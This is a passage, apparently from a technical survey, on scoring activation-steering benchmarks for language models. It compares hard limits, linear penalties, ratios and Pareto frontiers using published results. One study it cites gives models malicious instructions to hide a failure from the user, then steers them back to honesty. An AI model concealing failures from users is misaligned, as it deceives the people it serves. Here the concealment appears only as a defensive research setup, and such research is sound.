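One study compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For five personality traits and seven emotions, an LLM judge graded each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the target, for fluency, and for adherence to the prompt. A steering strength qualified only if its average fluency and average adherence were each above 85, so high fluency could not offset low adherence. Each method's score for a target was the highest expression grade among its qualifying strengths.

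The limits apply to averages, as in FaithSteer-BENCH. If nine replies in ten score 94 for fluency and the tenth scores 4, the average is still 85. A company that cares about the tenth user would need to limit the share of bad replies instead.

The study acknowledges that "Nothing makes 85 special" and repeats the selection with gates from 50 to 90. The table shows the average gain in expression over the unsteered models for CCS and the strongest competing method in each domain. Linear-AcT, one of the competitors, reshapes activations to match their distribution in examples of the target.

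| Domain and method | Gate of 75 | Gate of 80 | Gate of 85 | Gate of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, CCS | 33% | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Personality, Linear-AcT | 24% | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Emotion, CCS | 340% | 331% | 321% | 276% |
| Emotion, PCA | 292% | 274% | 249% | 201% |

The emotion gains are larger mainly because the unsteered models expressed little emotion. When the gate was raised to 90, CCS lost nearly half of its gain on personality and fell behind Linear-AcT. On emotion, CCS stayed ahead, and its lead over PCA grew from 48 to 75 percentage points. Weak methods hardly changed in either domain, because their replies were already good enough to pass.

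Linear-AcT's average rises slightly at the gate of 90 because no strength of Linear-AcT qualified for one of the five traits on Gemma, so the average covers only the other four. A stricter gate can only remove settings, so it could not have improved the result on any single trait. CCS qualified on all five traits, which makes the comparison at 90 uneven, as Xenos and colleagues point out. Giving Linear-AcT a gain of zero on the missing trait would have kept the comparison to the same five traits and would probably have lowered its average.

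The gate mattered only within a narrow range. Below about 70, changing it made little difference. No method's quality grades went above 95, so a gate of 95 would have admitted nothing. These figures depend on how generously this judge grades, so a gate of 85 could be much stricter or looser with a different judge.

Xenos and colleagues also tried a gate on AXBENCH, which is graded from 0 to 2. They kept only the concepts for which every method had a strength that passed the gate on every model. All 50 concepts remained with a gate of 1.2, 32 with 1.5, 11 with 1.6 and none with 1.7. Raising the gate from 1.4 to 1.5 increased PCA's apparent gain from 96% to 119% because it removed concepts that PCA handled badly. The study's main AXBENCH results therefore use no gate.

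### Limits on a stand-in for damage

Running a whole battery of tests at every strength takes time, so some researchers limit a cheaper measure instead. Siu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the unsteered model gives to a possible next token (a word or part of a word) and *q* is the steered model's probability for it, one form of the divergence is:

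Divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. SteeringSafety calculates it at the last token of ordinary instructions, just before the model begins its reply, and discards any setting with an average divergence above 0.1. Suppose the unsteered model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. SteeringSafety would keep a setting that changes these to 60% and 40%, a divergence of 0.09, but discard one that changes them to 58% and 42%, a divergence of 0.11.

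This limit can be applied without grading replies, but it measures change rather than damage, and only at the start of a reply. It can miss changes that appear later in the reply or only in response to harmful or emotional requests. The 12.9-point shift in social behaviours under refusal steering, described earlier, came from settings that had passed the filter.

Siu and colleagues also run the methods without the filter to get the strongest possible effect on the target. Removing it can't lower the best target score on the validation set, because every setting that qualified before still qualifies. Entanglement, their measure of off-target change, could in principle rise or fall, since the filter doesn't use the off-target tests. A further version replaces the filter with a condition that turns steering on only when the activations for a prompt resemble those for the target. This leaves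 ordinary requests unsteered and allows stronger steering where it is needed.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, set their limit on coherence. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B malicious instructions, either to hide a failure from the user or to dismiss someone in distress, and tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. They chose the steering setting that scored highest on honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90% of the coherence the model had under good instructions.

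Uniform steering, the first of the three methods compared, adds the same vector at every token. The other two use a boundary between the activations of good and bad replies, and change only the tokens whose activations are on the bad side. One moves these activations to a fixed target value. The other reflects them across the boundary, so activations farther from it move more.

On Llama, all three methods recovered much of the lost honesty and compassion, with coherence scores of about 87 to 95 out of 100 at their best settings. On MMLU and two tests of conversation, uniform steering reduced general ability the most, and the reflecting method preserved it best. The fixed-target method reduced ability only when it steered Llama toward honesty. A well-written reply can still be wrong, so the coherence limit did not prevent these losses.

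Suppose a company added a second limit, a loss of at most five points on MMLU. Of the three methods, uniform steering would be the most likely to fail, and the fixed-target method would risk failing only for honesty on Llama. The company might then approve the fixed-target method for compassion but reject it for honesty, so it would have to test each combination of method, model and target.

A method that passes on the first reply may still fail later in a conversation. Herbster and colleagues chose their settings using single replies and then ran conversations of five or ten turns, in which uniform steering made the model repeat itself much more than the other two methods did. In a similar test, Xenos and colleagues found that the share of replies with at least a middling fluency grade fell from 65% to 13% over 20 turns with CAA, and from 98% to 83% with CCS. A benchmark for chatbots should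 test its limits on conversations as long as the ones people have with them.

### Measurement error near a limit

A limit gives a yes-or-no verdict, but test scores have random error. If a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of that score is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.020, or about two percentage points

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one involves two such scores. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points. If the limit were a loss of two points, a method with a true loss of one point would then fail about 37% of the time, and a method with a true loss of three points would pass equally often.

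Testers can do much better by giving both models the same questions and counting how many answers change. Let *b* be the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and *c* the share that go from wrong to right. The loss is *b* − *c*, and its standard error with *n* questions is:

√{[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / *n*}

If *b* is 3.5% and *c* is 1.5%, the loss is two points and the standard error is only 1.0 point. The methods with true losses of one and three points would now get the wrong verdict about 16% of the time. The benefit shrinks when steering changes many answers in both directions. If *b* is 11% and *c* is 9%, the loss is still two points, but the standard error is 2.0 points.

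Benchmark designers also have to decide who carries the burden of proof. With a standard error of 1.0, a rule that requires 95% confidence that the loss is below two points passes only methods with a measured loss of about 0.4 points or less. A rule that fails a method only when there is 95% confidence that the loss is above two points passes methods with measured losses of up to about 3.6. For safety, it makes sense to require developers to show that their method is safe. Measured losses between about 0.4 and 3.6 points should be reported as "undecided" and followed up with more questions. About 2,000 questions would halve the standard error to 0.5.

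Some FaithSteer-BENCH verdicts are uncertain. CAA on Qwen passed the utility gate by a quarter of a percentage point. The paper gives the underlying test scores to two decimals, and if those are rounded, the exact scores could fail the gate. The accuracies on the refusal questions rise in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions. If so, a method needs three more correct answers to reach the required accuracy gain of 0.05.

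Trying many strengths makes the problem worse. Suppose a method is tested at ten strengths, each with a true loss of three points and a standard error of one point. If the errors were independent, there would be about an 82% chance that at least one strength would appear to meet the two-point limit. In practice, strengths tested on the same questions share some of their error, so the chance would be lower. The final check therefore needs new questions. Xenos and colleagues cross-validate the other settings of CCS but choose the strength without this check, so some of their reported scores may be slightly too high.

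An average score is of little use for rare but serious failures. If a model gives no harmful replies to 110 prompts, about the size of SteeringSafety's smallest datasets, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7% (with 95% confidence). Testers would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 1,000.

### Who should set the limit?

The four studies set their limits in different ways. Ding and colleagues used results on a separate development set to choose cutoffs that seemed to separate acceptable methods from unreliable ones. They fixed the cutoffs before the reported tests and applied them to every method, so they could not adjust them afterwards to favour one. But limits based on what current methods achieve are a poor guide to what users need. If every method had done worse on the development set, the same procedure might have produced a more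 lenient limit.

Siu and colleagues took their divergence limit of 0.1 from earlier work, which makes the results easier to compare. Xenos and colleagues use round numbers, as do Herbster and colleagues. Round numbers are reasonable for research if the paper also shows what happens at other values, as Xenos and colleagues do. Meeting any of these limits doesn't establish that a method is safe enough for a particular product.

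A product's limit should be based on the consequences of failure. In the warmth experiment, fine-tuning raised the error rate on medical questions by 8.6 percentage points. For an advice service that answers 10,000 such questions a week, that would mean 860 more wrong answers. A limit of two points would still allow 200 more. People can debate whether 200 is acceptable in a way they can't debate a divergence of 0.1. The company can estimate these numbers, but it profits from the steering while its users are harmed by the errors, so it should not decide alone. Doctors, patients' representatives or a regulator would have a better claim to set the medical limit, while the company could reasonably set its own limits for style or fluency.

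Whoever sets the floor should choose it before seeing the scores, because anyone who knows the nine results for A, B and C can pick a floor that makes any of the three win. A benchmark's designers can let users choose their own floor by publishing the best qualifying target score at each one, as the table at the start does for three floors. The advice service could then look up the result at 0.95, while a company that generates jokes might accept a floor of 0.60.

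## How much damage should a gain in steering be allowed to buy?

A hard limit ignores any damage that stays within it. A penalty charges for all of it, by subtracting from the target score in proportion to the collateral damage:

Score = T − λD

The penalty weight, λ, is the amount subtracted from the target score for each unit of damage. With λ = 1, C's medium setting scores 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The unsteered model always scores 0, so a negative score means that not steering would be better at that weight. The table gives each method's best score at four weights.

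| λ | Method A | Method B | Method C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.442 (strong) | 0.656 (strong) | 0.810 (strong) | C |
| 0.5 | 0.430 (strong) | 0.560 (strong) | 0.650 (medium) | C |
| 1.1 | 0.406 (strong) | 0.430 (medium) | 0.410 (medium) | B |
| 2 | 0.370 (strong) | 0.300 (weak) | 0.100 (weak) | A |

C scores highest when λ is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 1.25, and A when it is between 1.25 and 30. C's medium setting has 0.20 more target score than B's and does 0.20 more damage, so the two tie at λ = 0.20/0.20 = 1. B's medium setting has 0.20 more target score than A's strong one and does 0.16 more damage, so they tie at λ = 0.20/0.16 = 1.25. Above 30, the damage penalty exceeds the gain even for A's weak setting, so leaving the model alone scores highest.

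B's lead over the next method is never more than about 0.022, so ordinary measurement error could easily reverse it. At λ = 1.1, the three methods would effectively be tied.

Under a linear penalty, the gain in steering needed to offset a unit of damage is always the same, whereas under a harmonic mean it depends on the scores. A linear penalty therefore treats a fall in R from 1.00 to 0.90 the same as a fall from 0.40 to 0.30. That makes sense if D counts wrong answers and each one does about the same harm, but less sense if users would hardly notice the first fall and would abandon the model after the second.

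The formula also raises a method's score when steering improves off-target performance, because D is then negative. With λ = 1, a method with T = 0.40 and D = −0.05 scores 0.45 and beats one with T = 0.44 and no side effects. Designers who only want to deter damage can count negative values of D as zero.

### Good settings that no weight selects

Eight of the nine settings are on the Pareto frontier, but only six of those eight score highest at some value of λ. The other two are B's weak setting (T = 0.50, D = 0.10) and its strong setting (T = 0.72, D = 0.32).

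To see why, compare B's strong setting with a mixture that uses B's medium setting for 40% of replies and C's medium setting for the other 60%. On average, the mixture does the same damage as B's strong setting, 0.32, but has a target score of 0.77 instead of 0.72, so it beats B's strong setting at every λ. The mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of its two settings, so one of them must score at least as high as the mixture. At every λ, then, either B's medium setting or C's medium setting beats B's strong one. The same argument rules out B's weak setting, using a mixture of A's strong setting and B's medium one.

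In optimization, a frontier point is "supported" if some set of weights selects it. *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that weighted sums may miss the unsupported points. On a plot of T against R, a string stretched around the outside of the frontier would touch only the supported points, because the others lie in dents.

Some frontiers are dented along their whole length, as when a method does a good deal of damage before the target behaviour appears. Suppose damage is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at four strengths, and the target scores are 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. The strongest setting wins when λ is below 2, the unsteered model wins when it is above 2, and the three settings in between never win. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the same tendency toward extreme solutions and treats linear weights as problematic when the frontier's shape is unknown in advance.

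It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that for a large number of points scattered at random in a square, linear weights can reach between half and five-sixths of the frontier on average. In its experiments, the share was about 0.7. These figures are only a rough guide for steering results, which are not randomly scattered. In a bias-mitigation experiment, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared linear weights with a search method that can reach the dents. The two frontiers looked much alike, although the linear weights needed more searching.

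The missed settings matter most to someone with a firm limit on damage. A company that can accept damage of at most 0.10 should choose B's weak setting, which has a target score of 0.50. If it tried every λ and kept the best winner within its limit, it would end up with A's strong setting, which has a target score of 0.45.

### Units and hidden weights

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the two scores. If a benchmark multiplies T by *a* and D by *b* without changing λ, it ranks methods as if the weight were λ*b*/*a*. Suppose the designers choose λ = 1.1 and later start grading the target from 0 to 2, as AXBENCH does, instead of from 0 to 1. The effective weight drops to 0.55, and C replaces B as the winner.

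Rescaling each measure to run from its lowest observed value to its highest makes the weight depend on which results are included. Across the nine settings, T has a range of 0.65 and D a range of 0.69, so a nominal weight of 1 becomes an effective weight of 0.94, and C, the most aggressive method, wins with its medium setting. Without C's strong setting, the ranges shrink to 0.55 and 0.39, the effective weight rises to 1.41, and A, the most cautious method, wins, even though the omitted setting wins at neither weight.

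Benchmarks can also give different kinds of damage their own weights:

Score = T − λ₁ × accuracy loss − λ₂ × safety loss

Suppose two methods both have a T of 0.70. One loses 0.10 in accuracy and 0.02 in safety, and the other loses 0.02 in accuracy and 0.10 in safety. With both weights at 1, they tie at 0.58. With a safety weight of 5, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.18. Readers can see that the designers value one unit of safety as much as five units of accuracy, and those who disagree can recalculate the scores with a different weight. This makes the judgment easier to dispute than if it were hidden, but the designers still need a reason from outside the formula for choosing 5 instead of 3 or 50.

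Any finite weight also lets a gain in steering offset a loss of safety. With a safety weight of 5, a 0.10 gain in target score offsets a safety loss of 0.02. If safety is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, that loss could mean two more harmful answers per hundred such requests. Designers who think no gain in empathy could justify this should set a hard limit for safety and use weights for everything else. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon et al., 2022) lists this combination among the options for ranking search systems.

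### What feature steering costs

We can use real results to calculate what λ someone would need to prefer one method to another. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer tool, which turns a plain-language request into a change to the model's activations. It generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and works out new values for those features.

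The test covered 14 behaviours, including being humorous, empathetic, concise and misleading. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects, explaining their reasoning before each answer. Each model answered without steering, with the behaviour requested in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with the prompt and Auto Steer together, which produced 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o-mini graded the behaviour and coherence of each response on five-point scales. A response without a valid answer counted as wrong.

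| Model and method | Behaviour (1 to 5) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

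Prompting did at least as well as no steering on every measure, so Auto Steer has to justify itself against prompting. It raised the behaviour score by a further 0.36 points on the 8B model and 0.46 on the 70B model, while accuracy fell by 19.9 and 13.5 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the break-even price:

8B: 0.36 / 19.9 = 0.018 behaviour points per accuracy point

70B: 0.46 / 13.5 = 0.034 behaviour points per accuracy point

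Gaining a full extra point of behaviour would lower accuracy by about 56 percentage points at the 8B model's rate and 29 at the 70B model's. Someone who values accuracy more highly than these rates imply should use the prompt.

To compare these trade-offs with the invented example, we can rescale behaviour scores to run from 0 to 1 and divide each accuracy by the unsteered model's. Auto Steer then beats prompting only if λ is below about 0.29 on the 8B model and 0.73 on the 70B model. At λ = 0.5, prompting scores higher on the 8B model and Auto Steer scores higher on the 70B model.

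The calculation so far ignores coherence, which fell by 2.38 points on the 8B model and 1.05 on the 70B model. Even a user who cared nothing for accuracy would prefer Auto Steer only if they valued a point of coherence at less than 0.15 behaviour points on the 8B model, or 0.44 on the 70B model. If a user values it at 0.10, the coherence loss on the 8B model cancels 0.24 of the 0.36-point gain, and the break-even value for accuracy falls from 0.018 to 0.006. On the 70B model, it falls only from 0.034 to about 0.027.

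Penalizing losses in both coherence and accuracy probably counts some damage twice, because one garbled response can lower both scores. Sprejer and colleagues found that less coherent responses were also less accurate (a correlation of about 0.3 on each model), and that responses without a valid answer tended to be incoherent.

The combined method is a real example of the gap in linear weights. On the 8B model, it beats Auto Steer alone on all three measures, so it scores higher under any positive weights. On the 70B model, it lies between prompting and Auto Steer on all three, and no method in the table dominates it. But using the prompt for half of the replies and Auto Steer for the other half would give averages of 3.34 for behaviour, 4.42 for coherence and 80.2% for accuracy, all slightly better than the combined method's. Under any positive weights, then, either prompting or Auto Steer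 would outscore it, though an increase of about 0.01 in its behaviour score would be enough to change this.

These trade-off figures are averages over very different behaviours. On the 8B model, Auto Steer left accuracy at 60.8% when the target was a concise answer but cut it to 24.7%, roughly chance level, when the target was an educational one. The unsteered models already scored about 4.9 for professional tone, so steering could improve it very little but could still do damage.

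These figures for damage per unit of gain also apply to only one steering strength. Sprejer and colleagues used the vendor's recommended setting, which is what most customers would get, and acknowledge that weaker steering might preserve more accuracy. If damage grows faster than the target behaviour as steering gets stronger, the first part of the gain caused less damage per unit than these averages suggest, and the last part caused more.

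### Dividing steering by damage

A ratio seems to avoid the need for a weight. Instead of choosing λ, the benchmark divides the target score by the damage.

| T/D | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30 | 20 | 11.3 |
| Method B | 5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Method C | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Every method has its highest ratio at its weakest setting, and A's weak setting has by far the highest overall, although it achieves only 30% of what the user asked for. An even weaker setting, with T = 0.05 and D = 0.001, would score higher still, at 50.

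The ratio contains an implicit weight on damage. A setting's penalized score, T − λD, reaches zero when λ = T/D, so the ratio is the largest weight at which the setting is still worth using. Ranking by ratio therefore favors the setting that remains worth using under the heaviest penalty. For A's weak setting, that limit is λ = 30, a weight that almost nobody who wanted to steer a model would choose.

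The ratio is unreliable when damage is close to zero. It is undefined for a method that steers without side effects, even though that method should rank first. If steering slightly improves off-target performance, the ratio is negative and the method ranks last. Rounding can also change the ratio substantially, since an R reported as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the ratio for A's weak setting anywhere from 20 to 60.

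Adding a constant to the denominator prevents the division by zero but again requires choosing a weight. If the score is T/(D + *c*), A scores highest with *c* = 0.1, B with 0.4 and C with 0.5.

### The ratios in SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement, both defined earlier. The table gives the ratio for each target and model. DIM has no refusal result on Gemma because none of its settings passed the study's filter.

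| Target and model | ACE | DIM | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal, Gemma | 5.96 | none | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Less refusal, Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Less refusal, Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Less hallucination, Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Less hallucination, Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Less hallucination, Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
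| Less bias, Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Less bias, Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Less bias, Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

LAT has the best bias ratios on Gemma (7.05) and Qwen (8.37). But every method closed less than 20% of the gap between the unsteered model's bias score and a perfect one, and Siu and colleagues describe LAT's absolute effectiveness as low. With effectiveness below 0.20, a ratio of 8.37 means that entanglement was below 0.024, so LAT scores well largely because it caused very little collateral damage.

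DIM's refusal result on Qwen scores 4.62, about half of LAT's 8.37, even though DIM closed more than half of the gap. If the ratio is a simple quotient, DIM's entanglement must have been above 0.10. LAT made a small change with few side effects, while DIM made a large change with considerable ones. Comparing their scores would therefore be of little help to someone who needed a large change.

The bias ratios also look better than they would on a common scale, because only effectiveness is divided by the headroom. If an unsteered model scored 0.85 on a bias test, closing 7% of its headroom would raise the score by about one percentage point. A ratio of 7 would then mean roughly one point of improvement for each point of drift.

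Negative ratios mean that steering made the target behaviour worse, since entanglement cannot be negative. Their size is misleading because more entanglement brings them closer to zero. Suppose two methods both have an effectiveness of −0.10, but the first has an entanglement of 0.05 and the second 0.50. Their ratios are −2 and −0.2, so the second method ranks higher even though it did the same harm to the target and moved everything else ten times as far. A benchmark that uses ratios should list such methods as failures and leave them unranked.

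PCA has the best hallucination ratio on Llama, 1.76, but the ratio would be higher if entanglement did not include improvements in some social behaviours. Dividing by only the harmful part of entanglement would correct this.

Siu and colleagues report that the ranking by ratio is stable across three sizes of Qwen. On bias, LAT ranks first at every size, but the order of the methods below it changes. DIM's bias ratio is −2.75 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the worst of the five. It rises to 0.54 on the 3-billion model and to 6.88 on the 7-billion model, where it is the second best.

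### When a ratio is useful

A ratio measures efficiency, which some users want to know. A company that needs only a slight change in tone, for example, is best served by the method that achieves it with the least damage. The ratio would be a complete summary if T and D both grew in proportion to steering strength. Each method's ratio would then be the same at every strength, and the method with the higher ratio would do less damage at any target score both could reach.

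Neither condition holds for the invented methods. A's ratio falls from 30 to 11.3 as its steering gets stronger, and its target score stops at 0.45. Extrapolating from the ratio at the weak setting would suggest that A could reach a target score of 0.95 with damage of only about 0.03, which is far outside anything in the data.

The simplest safeguard is to report the target score next to the ratio, so readers can see when a method is efficient only because it does little. A benchmark that needs a ranking can first exclude settings below a minimum target score. With a minimum of 0.60, B's medium setting has the best ratio (3.3), and with a minimum of 0.80, C's medium setting does (2.1). The choice of minimum can therefore change which method ranks first, and it is as much a judgment about users' needs as the choice of λ would be.

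### Can the methods supply the price?

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) ranks language-processing models on performance, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. To combine measures with different units, it uses an idea from economics called the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that a person would give up for a little more of another while remaining equally satisfied. *Dynaboard* estimates such a rate for each measure and uses it to convert them all into units of performance.

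The procedure sorts the models by performance. For each neighbouring pair, it divides the difference in the other measure, such as memory saved, by the difference in performance. The exchange rate is the average size of these ratios, ignoring their signs. If it is 0.5 gigabytes per point of accuracy, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The final score is a weighted average of the converted measures. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest, because equal weights could favour a tiny, fast model that gets most answers wrong.

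With the conversion, the choice of units doesn't affect the ranking. Measuring memory in megabytes, for example, would multiply both the measure and its exchange rate by the same number. Ma and colleagues also found that the conversion is less distorted by extreme values than standardizing each measure by its average and spread. With standardization, the large model T5 often ranked below a baseline that always gives the same answer, because T5 used so much memory.

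However, the exchange rate comes from the models on the leaderboard, and applying it to users requires strong assumptions. Ma and colleagues assume that all the models would satisfy a user equally, so the differences between them show which trades are acceptable. This can't be true when one model beats another on both measures, so they add an assumption that lets them treat those differences as trades too. They stress that the resulting rate is only a starting point for users to adjust.

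Applied to steering, the method can pick a winner regardless of what users want. At the medium settings of A, B and C, with R as the second measure, R falls by 0.72 for each unit of T gained between A and B, and by 1.00 between B and C. The average is 0.86, which gives a λ of 1/0.86 = 1.16, and B wins. With three methods and equal weights, the middle one always wins if R falls faster with each further gain in T, because the average rate lies between the two rates.

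A poor new entry can also change the penalty for damage. Suppose someone submits a method with T = 0.66 and R = 0.10, far worse than C's medium setting on both measures. Its T is only 0.01 above B's but its R is 0.70 below, so that pair gives a rate of 70. The average rate jumps from 0.86 to about 24, the effective λ falls to 0.04, and C wins because damage now has almost no effect on the score. Ma and colleagues warn that scores change as models join, and that the smallest performance gap they include can affect the ranking.

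Dynaboard's adjustable weights are a better example for steerability benchmarks to follow than its default trade-off between metrics. Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes. In one sentiment analysis example, giving more weight to speed and memory moved FastText, a small and fast classifier, from last place to third, although its accuracy was 53%, against 76% for the leader.

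Santhanam and colleagues took this further by plotting which search system won across a wide range of weights on accuracy, cost and speed. On their main dataset, versions of ColBERTv2 generally won when accuracy mattered most, and BT-SPLADE-L generally won when cost and speed mattered much more. BM25, an older keyword method, won only when accuracy had almost no weight. People who disagree about the weights can use such a plot to check whether their disagreement affects the choice of system.

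A benchmark could publish the turning points (1 and 1.25 in the invented example) and ask the people affected which settings they prefer. Someone who prefers B's medium setting to both C's medium setting and A's strong one has a λ between 1 and 1.25, and doesn't need to know what λ is to answer. This assumes that they would accept the same trade-off at every level of damage, which a second question should check. A person who would gladly give up 0.01 of a model's performance for 0.01 of empathy may refuse to give up 0.40 for 0.40, and then no single λ describes what they want.

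## Do real methods change places when the scoring changes?

Real methods do change places when the scoring formula changes, but rankings also move when researchers choose steering strengths differently, provide less training data or test another model. The most useful evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran 23 steering methods and a random control on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The control builds a steering vector after shuffling the training examples, so its score gives a rough estimate of how much a method can gain by luck.

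### Twenty-three methods on one benchmark

Their benchmark, SteerScope, has 15 measures. An LLM judge grades the concept from 0 to 2, as in AXBENCH, and eleven other measures cover damage. The remaining three test whether the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. To combine the eleven damage measures, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the width of that measure's scale, average over the target concepts, and then take a plain average:

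Composite damage = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of a tenth of the scale. Gains can cancel losses. Social bias counts twice as much as mathematics because it has two measures.

A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, trains a steering direction for every layer and varies the strength from token to token. On the larger model, it raised the concept grade by 1.30 points with composite damage of 0.12. It scored higher than Prompt Steering, in which a language model writes a prompt for each concept, on both the concept grade and AXBENCH's harmonic mean. But every activation method that steered more strongly than the prompt also did more damage on average.

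Yang and colleagues checked whether this result depended on equal weights by trying a million random sets of weights. When they drew weights evenly from all possible sets, 99.83% of draws on the smaller model and 99.92% on the larger had no other setting that beat Prompt Steering on both concept and damage. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the shares fell to 88.61% and 92.07%.

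So the claim that no method beats prompting on both steering and damage hardly depends on how the different kinds of damage are weighted. However, the test does not vary how heavily damage counts relative to steering, and that determines whether prompting scores higher than a method such as A-PSR, which steers more but also does more damage.

The individual damage measures agree less well. For each pair of measures, Yang and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation between the two rankings of methods, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed. Agreement was mixed on the smaller model and generally stronger on the larger one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the small model fails many of the harder questions even without steering, so it has little performance to lose.

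On the larger model, false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures, possibly because steering that makes the model less likely to refuse also prevents some false refusals. A benchmark that used only this measure could therefore rank methods quite differently from one that used MMLU.

### A recount under other formulas

The methods can also be rescored from the published tables, which list each method's average change in concept, relevance and fluency for 50 text concepts and English prompts. The strengths are fixed at the values with the best harmonic mean, so only the formula changes in the table below. The table covers the larger model and the eleven methods whose harmonic mean rose by more than 0.5. The loss column is the sum of the losses in relevance and fluency, and the last two columns rank methods by concept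 gain minus λ times that loss.

| Method | Concept gain | Loss | Rank by concept gain | Rank by harmonic mean | Rank at λ = 1 | Rank at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Prompt Steering | 1.45 | 0.49 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.81 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.53 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
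| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.52 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| S-PSR | 1.22 | 0.47 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.60 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Prompt Steering | 1.08 | 0.08 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.73 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.29 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

(S-PSR is A-PSR applied at a single layer. HyperSteer and FLAS use a trained network to produce the intervention from a description of the concept. The fine-tuning result covers only 15 concepts.)

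Rankings change most when the score ignores damage altogether. Prompt Steering ranks ninth by concept gain but second by harmonic mean, while ReFT-r1 drops from fifth to last. Simple Prompt Steering ranks first by concept gain because its fixed instruction is to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. The model follows this instruction, and relevance falls by 0.51.

Once a scoring rule includes damage, the choice of formula affects the ranking much less. The harmonic mean and the penalty with λ = 1 give the same order, except that HyperSteer and LoReFT, whose penalized scores differ by less than 0.01, swap places. With λ = 2, LoRA rises four places and the prompt moves ahead of A-PSR.

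On concept gain and loss together, either A-PSR or Prompt Steering dominates every other method in the table except Simple Prompt Steering, so any rule that rewards steering and penalizes this loss puts one of those three methods first. Simple Prompt Steering wins when λ is below about 0.23, A-PSR wins between 0.23 and 1.47, and Prompt Steering wins from 1.47 to about 13.6. Above that, the unsteered model scores highest.

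On the smaller model, A-PSR falls behind Prompt Steering once λ reaches 0.83. At a λ of 1, A-PSR is therefore the better choice on the larger model and Prompt Steering on the smaller one. These thresholds cover only relevance and fluency, and a heavy penalty on damage would also favor weaker settings, so they don't show how heavily damage in general must be penalized before the ranking changes.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) provides a second case. The method trains small additions to a model's attention layers on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On AXBENCH, it had a higher harmonic mean than prompting on all six models tested, but a lower instruction grade on five. On Gemma-2-9B, MetaSteer's harmonic mean was 1.52, compared with 1.24 for prompting, and its instruction grade was 1.58, compared with 1.80. If the scoring required an average instruction grade of at least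 1.70, prompting would win on both Gemma models and MetaSteer would win on the other four.

The harmonic means in that comparison match what you get by averaging the grades first and then taking the harmonic mean. This order never gives a lower score than taking each response's harmonic mean and then averaging, which may partly explain why prompting scores 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B here but about 0.71 in the original AXBENCH results. The two tables may also use different concepts, so they are not directly comparable.

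### Rankings that depend on the other entrants

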